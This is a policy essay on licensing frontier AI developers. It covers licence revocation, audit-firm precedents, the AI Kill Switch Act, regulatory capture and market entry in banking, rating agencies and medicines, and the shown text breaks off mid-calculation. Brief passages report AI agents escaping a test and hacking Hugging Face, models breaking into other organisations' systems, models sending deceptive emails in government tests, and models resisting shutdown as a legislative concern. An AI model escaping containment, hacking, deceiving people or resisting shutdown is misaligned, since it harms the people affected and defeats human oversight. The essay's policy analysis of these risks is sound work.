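Revoking a license to train doesn't have to interrupt anyone's service, because customers could keep using the developer's existing models for months while they looked for another supplier. The regulator should therefore be more willing to revoke such a license than to order a widely used model off the market. But if the developer has lost its license because its security is bad, leaving it in charge of its existing models may be the larger danger.

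The Fable episode is some evidence that a government will act against a large developer. Anthropic described Fable as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, yet officials gave the company no time to prepare. But the restrictions lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models remained available. Permanently closing a leading developer would take much more nerve.

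### Arthur Andersen and the firms that were left

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows how difficult it can be to punish one of a few large firms. It was one of five firms that audited most of the world's biggest companies, and it employed about 85,000 people. In March 2002 the US Justice Department charged it with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded documents about Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. Clients began leaving well before the trial. A jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August it had given up auditing public companies in the United States.

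In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction because the judge's instructions had let the jury convict too easily. By then almost nothing was left of the firm. An accusation could also drive away an AI developer's customers and staff before it was proved, and winning an appeal would not bring them back.

Andersen's collapse did little to help smaller auditors. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2003 that 87 percent of the nearly 1,100 former Andersen clients it studied had moved to one of the four remaining large firms. If a leading AI developer closed without a plan, its customers would probably also move to the other leading developers, since only those developers would have a comparable product.

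Afterwards the authorities were more careful. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four remaining large accounting firms, admitted helping wealthy clients evade taxes. Prosecutors let it avoid a conviction by paying $456 million and accepting an outside monitor. The attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, acknowledged that convicting an organization could hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. KPMG's cooperation and change of leadership also counted in its favor, but the other large firms could see that prosecutors feared another collapse.

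A more useful precedent is from 2004, when a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission barred Ernst & Young from taking new public audit clients for six months. The firm had broken independence rules by doing business with a company it audited. It lost potential income, but its existing clients kept their auditor. The AI equivalent would be to stop a developer from training larger models, or from signing up new customers, while existing customers kept using its current products.

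Even a short suspension can destroy a firm if it stops most of its work. In 2006 Japan's financial regulator suspended most of the auditing work of ChuoAoyama, one of the country's four largest audit firms, for two months over an accounting fraud at a cosmetics company. Many clients left. The firm reopened under a new name but closed for good in 2007. Meanwhile PwC, the international network it belonged to, had founded a second Japanese firm and staffed it largely with ChuoAoyama's accountants. The new firm entered the market quickly because it had experienced staff and the backing of a well-known network.

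### Revocation as punishment or favor

A government that can easily revoke licenses could use them to reward friends and punish critics. The Center for American Progress accepts that the restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have imposed them too. It worries that outsiders can't tell whether they were legitimate. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and was trying in court to have it designated a "supply chain risk". The center imagines a president blocking one company's model while allowing one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested, or giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

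The threat of arbitrary revocation would harm newcomers even if it were never carried out, because investors would demand higher returns for the risk. The $30 billion cluster in the earlier example would take almost a year longer to pay for itself if the developer also had a 5 percent chance each year of losing its license and earning nothing more from the cluster. Incumbents could hire lawyers and lobbyists to reduce the risk, but a start-up would have fewer of both.

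The center would let the executive temporarily restrict a model if it disclosed the decision, the courts could review it and perhaps Congress could override it. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. The Senate draft already provides for court review.

It would also help if an emergency suspension lapsed after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it, because officials would then have to produce evidence quickly. If publishing that evidence would help attackers, the judge could examine it in private. Another useful rule would require the regulator to run the same test on comparable models from other developers before making a restriction permanent. If eight other models really could write the code that worried officials in June, testing them would have shown that blocking Fable alone achieved little.

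### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill for emergency shutdowns in July 2026. Roll Call reports that it followed an incident in which an AI agent built from OpenAI models, including an unreleased one, escaped from a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Lieu (2026) argues in *AI is already too powerful* that the June restrictions also showed the need for a law, because officials had no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

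The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from running and to cut off its users. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. In an emergency, the process would go like this:

1. The department determines that a covered incident has occurred. Examples are a model that resists a lawful shutdown, pursues a goal its developer did not intend, or unexpectedly causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.
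2. It orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident.
3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and records, and warns its users. The department then checks that it has complied, and reports to Congress.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails.
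5. The company has 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

This gives a company more protection than Anthropic had in June, though the bill sets no expiry date for an order. The fine for disobeying could reach $20 million a day. Anthropic spent about $110 million a day on computing in late 2026, so a large developer could afford to disobey for a while. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

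The bill would mostly exempt newcomers. It covers companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, and models whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices. Purely academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. A start-up with a dangerous model but no revenue would also be exempt, unless the department changed the definitions, which it would have to update every year.

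The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens within structured testing, and the agent was taking a test when it escaped. A court might decide that the exclusion ended when the agent got out, but Congress could easily write that into the bill. The department could issue an emergency order only after an incident, so an order could not prevent the first one. The bill also covers only models that are running, so the company could keep training new ones.

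### What happens to the developer afterwards

If a developer permanently loses its license, someone has to look after its model weights. Deleting them would prevent theft, but it would also destroy evidence and cut off customers. Leaving them with a company that is losing money and staff would be risky. It would be better for the regulator to start supervising them immediately, using the protected account the developer set up when it got its license. The regulator could then decide whether to delete them, keep them for research or move them to another licensee.

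Bankruptcy could interfere with revocation. Creditors would want the weights sold to the highest bidder, so the law should limit the sale to developers cleared to guard them. The NextWave case showed that the regulator should also revoke the license for the security failure, not for an unpaid fee.

The computing capacity could pass to a new owner if the lenders agreed, as in a buy-out at the end of a license. Employees are free to leave, and the most capable will have offers within days. The regulator could bar the managers responsible for the breach from working for another licensee, and the law could cancel any contract terms that stop other employees from joining a competitor. Service to customers would need to continue for perhaps six months, unless the models themselves were unsafe.

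A planned transfer could keep much of a revoked licensee's business together and let a newcomer in. Each licensee would have to maintain a plan for handing over its weights, contracts and key staff, much as large American banks must plan for their own failure. If the regulator revoked a license, it would offer the whole business first to qualified developers without one. A competing licensee would usually pay more, because it would gain customers and avoid a new rival. But if there were five licensees, selling to a competitor would leave four, while selling to a newcomer would keep five.

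The regulator would need to clear possible buyers in advance, because a security review takes months and the business could collapse in weeks. It could keep a list of developers that had passed the review but had no license because of the cap. The list would also make the threat of revocation more believable, since officials would know that someone could take over. An inexperienced buyer could inherit a model it didn't understand, so some of the original engineers would have to stay on under contract.

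Newcomers couldn't count on getting in by taking over a revoked license. If each of five licensees had a 4 percent chance of losing its license in any year, there would be a vacancy in about 18 percent of years. The first developer on the waiting list would wait more than five years on average and have to keep its staff and security ready the whole time.

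## Whether incumbents would shape the rules in their favor

Officials would probably ask the leading developers for advice when they wrote the entry criteria, since few other people have trained a frontier model. The developers could use that opportunity to keep others out. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic work on the subject, George Stigler argued that an industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it. It often succeeds, because each firm has a lot at stake while each customer loses too little to organize against it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let a new major carrier start since 1938.

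Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest, so lobbying for a good law doesn't count.

Lobbying is the most visible channel through which incumbents could shape the rules. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of AI lobbyists in the United States rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them. Officials also depend on companies for technical information, which the companies can withhold or present selectively. People also move between government and industry. Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI start-up Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have covered it. Mistral was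 a newcomer, so this channel is not limited to incumbents.

Firms may also write the standards themselves. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 it considered approving plastic pipe for electrical wiring. Plastic pipe would compete with steel pipe, so steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it at the annual meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the US Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against one of the companies, although firms are generally free to lobby a legislature for a law that hurts their competitors.

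### The case against licensing, step by step

For frontier AI, the argument from capture goes like this:

1. The leading developers know more about frontier AI than officials do.
2. They would gain from criteria that are expensive to meet.
3. The regulator would have to rely on them to write and apply the criteria.
4. The criteria will therefore exclude their rivals.

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, adds that the problem would worsen over time. Once a few companies had licenses, they could dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology. Neel Guha and colleagues argue more broadly in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that a rule aimed at one problem can aggravate another. Licensing, for example, might improve safety but leave fewer firms in the market.

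Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, has seen license holders shape the rules in their favor. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he recalls that the government once expected broadcasters to provide diverse voices, competition and fairness in return for their licenses. The licenses brought the industry economic power, which it turned into political power, and it gradually got these duties weakened or removed. Instead of licensing AI, Wheeler would set standards for everyone who offers it and create an expert agency to enforce them.

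His experience is a better argument against a cap on the number of licenses than against licensing in general, because radio frequencies are scarce and permission to train doesn't have to be. Somebody would also have to write his standards, and incumbents would want to help. But newcomers wouldn't need permission under his approach, so incumbents couldn't hold them up by delaying it.

A government can learn a good deal about the leading developers' models by testing them, although the developers know the most about their own models. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that two American models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its tests, such as sending deceptive emails (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

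Whether incumbents gain from expensive criteria depends on how close a newcomer is to entering. In the earlier auction example, four incumbents earn 20 each, and a fifth competitor would cut each firm's profit to 14. Suppose entry costs the newcomer 11, so it expects to gain 3. The government then adds a requirement that costs every firm the same amount.

| Cost of the requirement | Does the newcomer enter? | Profit of each incumbent |
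|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 14 |
| 2 | Yes | 12 |
| 4 | No | 16 |
| 7 | No | 13 |

An incumbent gains only if the requirement costs more than 3, enough to deter the newcomer, and less than 6, the amount the incumbent would lose to a new competitor. If no newcomer could afford to enter anyway, the requirement just costs the incumbent money. An economist Wei and colleagues interviewed thought this was the case in AI, and said that talk of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs.

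The result changes if the incumbents already do what the law would require, because the requirement then costs them nothing extra and they keep the full 20 once it deters the newcomer. A former congressional staffer in the same study suspected that large companies want to turn their existing practices into law for this reason. This is probably the most realistic form of capture for frontier AI, because a company can sincerely support regulation and look responsible while gaining an advantage.

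How much the regulator would rely on incumbents depends largely on whether it could afford to hire its own experts. Officials would hear both sides of rules on which incumbents disagree. For example, a requirement to guard model weights suits a company that keeps its models closed and hurts one that publishes them. Officials would hear less about rules that hurt only newcomers. Only a handful of companies attended the August 2026 briefing on the voluntary testing framework, Nolan reports, and smaller developers feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

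If incumbents do have this influence, they might use it to weaken the criteria, which would let newcomers in but protect the public less. Newcomers would do worst under criteria that demanded a lot of paperwork but little safety, because a company with a large compliance department could meet them easily.

### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees were American, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Each looked at a table of ways companies can influence policy and said which ones mattered. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and selective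 release of information in 9.

Most of the experts interviewed worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, and one thought this was not yet a goal because AI developers had not turned their products into a successful business. That view was reasonable in early 2024 but is now out of date. Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

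The study records what informed people suspected. It can't show that any company changed a law, or that the law would have been better without that company's influence. The sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before the United States had any rules on frontier models for companies to capture.

Other evidence supports the experts' main worry. A month after Altman asked the Senate for licenses in 2023, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to soften its AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in California, while Anthropic gave the bill cautious support after it was amended. Wei and colleagues add that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that many companies support regulation less in private than in public.

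If incumbents wanted a costly license to protect them, they would have little reason to behave this way. However, a company can oppose a law at first and try to shape it once it no longer looks avoidable. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected to a proposed national AI regulator in a phone call with President Trump in August 2026. He argued that the people appointed to the new body should share Trump's light-touch approach, but didn't ask Trump to drop the plan. The proposed regulator was modeled on FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reports that industry would also run the alternative under consideration.

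### The quarrel over Amodei's motives

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on developers to slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their offices. David Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down whenever they liked. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as telling them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Sacks also opposed an approval process because he thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline developers. When Amodei proposed legislation in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture". The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* similarly argues that rules designed for a company of Anthropic's size are barriers to entry for a start-up with ten employees.

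Sacks has a point about antitrust, because the law usually forbids competitors from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and for good reason. But a slowdown would hurt newcomers only if it also applied to them. Otherwise it would help them catch up. His worry that an approval process would replace liability doesn't fit the November outline, under which injured people could still sue a company that had followed the rules. Liability also works poorly against a small developer that could cause more damage than it could pay for.

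People who complain of regulatory capture can also have a stake in the rules. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Wei and colleagues question whether some of the companies and investors who complain of capture are sincere, and cite research on Boston, where talk of capture helped justify deregulating the market for taxis and other cars for hire.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar David Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to his plan. He thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He notes that Anthropic wants the government to impose the testing and auditing that the company already does, and that it prepared to sell shares to the public despite its worries.

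Karpf doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company, and if they earn a fifth of it, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors are backed by the government's power to punish. Karpf thinks Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron is a closer comparison. He wants stronger government enforcement, whereas Sacks wants no approval regime. The November outline partly answers Karpf, since the law would require evaluators and the government would license any outside organizations, but it doesn't resolve the difference in pay.

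Anthropic's shift from preferring disclosure to supporting binding rules can be read generously or cynically. In his June essay, Amodei explains that the company preferred disclosure in 2023 and 2024 because laws written too early might create pointless compliance work and miss the real risks. A cynic could reply that Anthropic wanted binding rules only once it could easily afford them. But the risks had also become clearer by 2026, when models from several companies had broken into other organizations' systems.

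A self-interested proposal can still be sound, so a legislature doesn't have to settle what motivates incumbents. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came out in favor of international limits on them. It expected to sell the substitutes, and the limits still worked. Legislatures should consider whether each licensing criterion reduces a real danger and whether a cheaper one would reduce it as much.

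Defenders of regulation also point to thresholds that exempt small developers, such as the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53. These protect a start-up with ten employees but do less for one that wants to compete at the frontier, particularly if the threshold is based on compute, because the start-up would have to cross it before earning any revenue.

Some groups that don't sell AI also want binding rules. The Center for American Progress has asked Congress for a framework with clear requirements for frontier models, and Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, objecting that a rulebook only companies can read doesn't work. Their support is evidence that the dangers are not just a sales pitch, but it doesn't guarantee that the details will be fair. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both liked laws against selling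 alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws closed their competitors. Similarly, public-spirited groups may win the argument for a license and then leave the companies to negotiate the criteria.

### The White House Accord

The leading companies have already begun writing standards together. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that developers of frontier models should have:

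- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives all the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg drafted the accord and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped win support for it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to the accord, but they did not sign it. The text contains no penalties or deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026) describes it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as formalized self-regulation. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks took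 it as a sign that the companies had accepted responsibility.

Developers can train a model without complying with the accord, so it is not currently an entry criterion. It could become one, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Voluntary safety policies followed a similar path. Anthropic published one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google produced their own versions. In 2025 California required every large frontier developer to publish one, and the companies that had already done so voluntarily were ready.

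A licensing office in a hurry might well copy the four layers into its application form. The internal checking team would be another fixed cost, which is hardest for small companies to bear. Start-ups are often run by a small board of founders and investors, so many would have to recruit outside directors for the committee. A university or national laboratory may have no corporate board of directors, and could be rejected for that reason even if its oversight was better than Meta's.

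The standards could also spread without a law. Insurers might ask for them, or courts might treat them as evidence of reasonable care. Nvidia could refuse to sell chips to developers that ignored them, though it has shown no sign of this and profits from having more customers. For now the accord looks more like companies choosing undemanding rules for themselves, as most of the experts in 2024 feared. The bigger risk to newcomers is the later meetings, where the companies will fill in the details and newcomers will probably not be represented.

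### Safeguards

Publishing the criteria is the easiest protection against rules that favor incumbents. It helps newcomers decide whether to apply and lets outsiders object to rules that officials might otherwise negotiate in private. The regulator should publish drafts, disclose which companies suggested the wording, and name the danger each criterion addresses. It could keep the details of sensitive tests secret and still publish the result a developer has to achieve.

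An AI regulator should accept different ways of achieving the result it requires. Brookings gives the example of Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that had to meet FCC standards because it emitted a weak radio signal. The standards limited the interference the toy could cause and left its design to the manufacturer. An AI regulator could likewise require independent oversight without insisting on a committee of directors, so that a university could use a panel of outside scientists.

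Publication alone won't keep incumbents from shaping the rules. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that transparency would do much to curb industry influence, and one said that the most important stage comes before anyone drafts a law.

A regulator with its own testing staff would depend less on what companies told it. A hundred specialists at $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, about what Anthropic spends on computing in nine hours. Congress would have to exempt them from the usual limits on federal pay, as it has done for some financial regulators. It could also make them wait a year before joining a company they had tested. A much longer ban might deter good applicants, since AI skills go out of date quickly. Wei and colleagues warn that such restrictions must still allow the government to recruit experts.

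Competition authorities could look for harm to newcomers that a safety agency might miss or ignore. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can already advise ministers publicly on how proposed laws would affect competition. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could estimate how many firms besides the incumbents could meet each draft criterion, and the AI regulator would have to publish a response. The commission could also send an observer to the companies' standards meetings. It shouldn't have a veto, because it isn't equipped to judge whether a model is dangerous.

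A rejected applicant needs a way to appeal. Courts are slow and tend to defer to the agency on technical matters. If a license is worth $10 billion, a year's delay costs the applicant about $1.3 billion at a 15 percent discount rate. A panel of technical experts with no ties to any licensee could decide within 90 days, which would reduce that cost to about $0.3 billion. The regulator should have to tell the applicant exactly why the application failed and what would change the decision. Incumbents should be able to submit safety evidence about an applicant, but they should not have the right to contest its application, as many hospitals can when a rival applies. An AI company could use that right to keep a newcomer in hearings while it improved its own models.

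## How open other licensed industries have stayed: banks, rating agencies and medicines

Even a regulator that incumbents didn't influence might write criteria that few newcomers could meet. New York's taxis and Britain's phone companies are no guide to how likely this is, because a cap limited entry there however good the applicants were. In banking, credit rating and medicines, anyone who meets the criteria can enter, but newcomers have fared very differently across the three.

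### New American banks after 2008

Founders of a US bank need a charter from a state or the federal government, and approval from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if they want to take insured deposits. An average of more than 130 new banks opened each year from 1976 to 2009, but only four opened in total from 2010 to 2015.

Many people blamed the rules that followed the financial crisis. In 2009, for example, the FDIC began requiring a new bank to follow its application's business plan for seven years instead of three. But interest rates had also fallen almost to zero, which hurts new banks more than established ones. A new bank has no older loans at higher rates, and it typically keeps over a fifth of its assets in very short-term loans to other banks.

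Adams and Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, tried to separate the two causes in *Where Are All the New Banks* (2014). They used records from about 3,100 counties to estimate how the number of new banks depended on interest rates, population, income and other local conditions. They included a variable for each major change in banking law, the last starting in 2010, and then predicted how many banks would have opened in different circumstances.

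| Economic conditions | Post-2010 effect included? | New banks predicted in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | No | 136 |
| 2013 | No | 34 |
| 2006 | Yes | 9 |

Weak demand and low interest rates alone would have cut the number of new banks by 75 percent, and the post-2010 effect alone would have cut it by 94 percent. The figures total more than 100 percent because either cause alone could have deterred the same founder. Adams and Gramlich don't attribute the 94 percent to regulation, since the variable also captures everything else that changed around 2010, such as investors' new fear of risk. They conclude that regulation alone could have caused between 0 and 93 percent of the decline.

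Some of their other evidence makes the new rules look less important. Existing banks also expanded into far fewer new areas, which a rule for new banks can't explain, and running costs did not visibly rise at either kind of bank. But interest rates can't fully explain the shortage of new banks either. In 2023 the Federal Reserve's main rate passed its 2006 level, yet fewer than 20 new banks opened. By then many financial start-ups had found that they could offer accounts without a charter by partnering with an existing bank.

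If Congress began licensing frontier AI just as investors lost interest in it, and no newcomers applied, it would be hard to tell whether licensing or the lack of investment had kept them out. Congress could make the effect of licensing easier to measure by applying the criteria to the largest developers first and to others a year or two later, then comparing how many firms entered at each size.

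Banks are a poor guide to the cost of entering frontier AI. Georgia requires $3 million of initial capital, and New York suggests that a bank in New York City may need over $30 million. The average new bank had $33 million in assets and could do well by serving one town, whereas an AI developer must compete with the best models in the world. The FDIC's seven-year rule is a closer parallel. The FDIC cut it back to three years in 2016, but even three would be far too long for AI. A developer held to a plan written in 2023 would have missed most of the methods that made later models good.

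### Staged licenses in Britain

British regulators made it easier to start a bank in 2013. They reduced the capital and liquid assets a new bank had to hold and let it get its license in two stages. In the first stage, called mobilization, a bank has a restricted license and can usually hold no more than £50,000 of deposits in total. It has about a year to raise the rest of its money, hire staff and finish its computer systems before the regulators lift the restrictions.

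With a restricted license, investors and the regulator don't have to wait for each other. Monzo, an app-based bank, got a restricted license in August 2016 and a full one in April 2017. But a restricted license doesn't guarantee funding. Bank North, which planned to lend to small businesses, got one in 2021 but couldn't raise enough money and closed in 2022.

Metro Bank, which opened in 2010, was Britain's first new high-street bank in more than a century. Since the reforms, regulators have authorized more than 20 new banks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators, found in a 2022 review that digital newcomers had about 8 percent of personal current accounts. Their share of deposits was smaller, because many customers still had their salaries paid into an older bank.

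No one has isolated the effect of the reforms. Smartphones made it possible to run a bank without branches, and a new service that moved customers' payments from one bank to another also started in 2013. But low interest rates evidently don't make new banks impossible, since the Bank of England kept its main rate at or below 0.5 percent until 2018. Britain did start with far fewer banks than the United States, so new banks there may have had more unhappy customers to win.

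Several of the newcomers built a business before they had a banking license. Monzo began with a prepaid card. Revolut offered payments and currency exchange under a lighter license. It got its restricted British banking license in July 2024, more than three years after applying, and by then had tens of millions of customers worldwide. A start-up relying on investors' money might not have survived the wait. AI developers could likewise start with models below the compute threshold, if customers would pay for them.

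A restricted bank also loses little by waiting, because current accounts change slowly, whereas an AI developer in a restricted first stage would fall further behind each month. A bank with £50,000 of deposits can fail without doing much harm, but a dangerous model could still be stolen from a small AI developer. A first-stage AI license would therefore have to require full security for any model the developer was allowed to train.

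### Rating agencies after 2006

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. US law made these opinions valuable. According to Carrier Management (2013), a federal regulator banned banks from holding bonds below investment grade in 1936, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings in its rules in 1975, but only those from S&P, Moody's and Fitch. These approved agencies are called nationally recognized statistical rating organizations. For the next three decades, SEC staff decided case by case which others to add. They had no formal criteria, but an agency more or less already needed national recognition to get the status that would help it gain that recognition.

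Congress replaced this system in 2006 with one close to open-ended licensing. The SEC must register an agency that meets the statutory requirements unless it finds, for example, that the agency lacks the money or management to produce ratings with integrity. The SEC may not regulate the agency's methods. An unregistered agency can still sell ratings.

The SEC registered ten credit rating agencies between September 2007 and June 2008, most of them already well established. The SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices* lists only three more registrations by January 2026, and no agency applied in 2024.

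The three largest credit rating agencies had 98.8 percent of all outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94.15 percent at the end of 2023, according to an annual staff report by the SEC (2025). At that pace, their share would take another 150 years to fall to half. They also collected 91.9 percent of the industry's revenue in 2023. In Britain, the same three firms had about 92 percent of the market in both 2021 and 2024, according to the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*, so American law alone can't explain their dominance.

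The total hides large differences, because government bonds make up three-quarters of all the ratings.

| Type of rating | Share of the three largest agencies, end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Government securities | 98.9% |
| Financial institutions | 88.7% |
| Corporate issuers | 86.4% |
| Asset-backed securities | 67.2% |
| Insurance companies | 58.6% |

Smaller agencies have done best in specialties. A.M. Best has more ratings of insurance companies than any other agency. In 2023 Kroll, a newer agency, rated 63 percent by value of new bonds backed by commercial mortgages, excluding those from government-backed agencies. That was a larger share than either Moody's or S&P rated. Several agencies usually rate each of these bonds, so an issuer could try Kroll while keeping a better-known agency.

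### Why registration brought so little turnover

Investors know the large agencies and can look back on decades of their ratings. A newcomer can't quickly build such a record, because a ten-year bond may take ten years to show whether its rating was sensible.

Investors' own rules add to the advantage. Many pension funds and fund managers can buy only bonds rated by particular agencies, and their guidelines often name the three largest. Open Banker, an opinion newsletter that favors reform, cites CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States, which accepts only those three in several of its investment programs. Some bond indexes also require ratings from named agencies, and index funds try to hold whatever is in the index. Index funds' share of long-term fund assets rose from 21 percent in 2011 to 43 percent in 2021. In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove their references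 to ratings, but it did not change these private rules.

Newcomers have done much better where a rule accepts any registered agency. American insurers use ratings to work out how much capital they need, and they increasingly rely on private ratings, which only the client and a few others can see. Insurance regulators, cited by the SEC, estimate that small and medium agencies issue more than 80 percent of the private ratings on insurers' investments.

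This success is not entirely reassuring, because insurers may shop around for generous ratings, which reduce the capital they need. Even public ratings may suffer from competition. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch gained market share, ratings from S&P and Moody's rose and became worse at predicting default. They compared industries in which Fitch had grown at different speeds. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, although the industries where Fitch grew fastest may have differed in other ways. An AI regulator that let developers choose their own safety testers should expect them to shop around too.

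One of the SEC's criteria also hurts small agencies by design. An agency may not rate anything for a client that provided 10 percent or more of its revenue in the previous year, because it might be afraid to upset that client. An agency with clients of equal size therefore needs at least 11. S&P can easily meet this rule, but a newcomer with only a few clients will nearly always break it. The SEC therefore gave temporary exemptions to Kroll in 2011 and Morningstar in 2012, and extended each twice while they found more clients. The SEC (2026) refused one to Egan-Jones, a small agency registered since 2007, partly because it had had years to comply. This approach seems sensible, and an AI regulator could likewise give newcomers extra time to meet criteria that depend on size, such as having several independent directors, but it shouldn't do so for criteria that prevent theft.

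Egan-Jones also shows how long a firm can stay out of a market after losing its registration. In January 2013 the SEC revoked the firm's registration to rate asset-backed and government securities because it had exaggerated its experience. Egan-Jones could reapply after 18 months, but SEC records show it applied only in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the SEC questioned whether the firm had adequate "financial and managerial resources". The SEC rejected the application in August, though Egan-Jones (2026) expects to be able to address the concerns. The firm reported 20 credit analysts in 2024, compared with 1,636 at S&P. Requiring adequate resources is reasonable, as long as the regulator defines "adequate".

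Reputation would matter for AI too, particularly to banks and government departments that have to justify their choice of supplier. If their purchasing rules named two or three developers, a license would do little to help the others. But a customer can test a new model on its own work in a few days, so an AI developer should be able to prove itself much faster than a rating agency. In other ways entry is easier for rating agencies, which publish their methods, need no large computing clusters and hold nothing as dangerous as a frontier model's weights. Since newcomers made so little progress even in a business with such modest costs, legal openness alone is unlikely to be enough for newcomers to succeed in AI.

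### How small companies get medicines approved

Medicines are the best evidence that strict approval and frequent entry can coexist. An American company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. It usually runs three phases of trials, first for safety in a few dozen people and finally for effectiveness in hundreds or thousands. The FDA then decides whether the company may sell the drug. About one in eight drugs that enter human trials is approved.

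In 2016, Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated that developing a drug cost $2.6 billion per approval, including the cost of failures and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. They used confidential data from ten companies. In 2020, Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated a median of about $1 billion, using public accounts for 63 drugs, many of them from smaller companies. Both figures are in the same range as the cost of a large training run.

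Small companies still develop many new drugs. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2021 that companies with annual revenue below $500 million had more than 70 percent of the drugs in the final phase of trials. Companies with revenue below $100 million had developed about a third of the new drugs approved since 2009. These drug counts can't show how many more small companies would exist under a weaker law. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that FDA regulation had badly reduced the research productivity of smaller American companies, while the largest gained more from weaker competition than they lost from the regulation.

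Small companies can afford the process mainly because investors don't have to pay for all of it at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three phases cost $10 million, $40 million and $250 million, and that a drug has a 60, 35 and 60 percent chance of passing each. Most drugs fail before the expensive phase, so the average spending per drug is:

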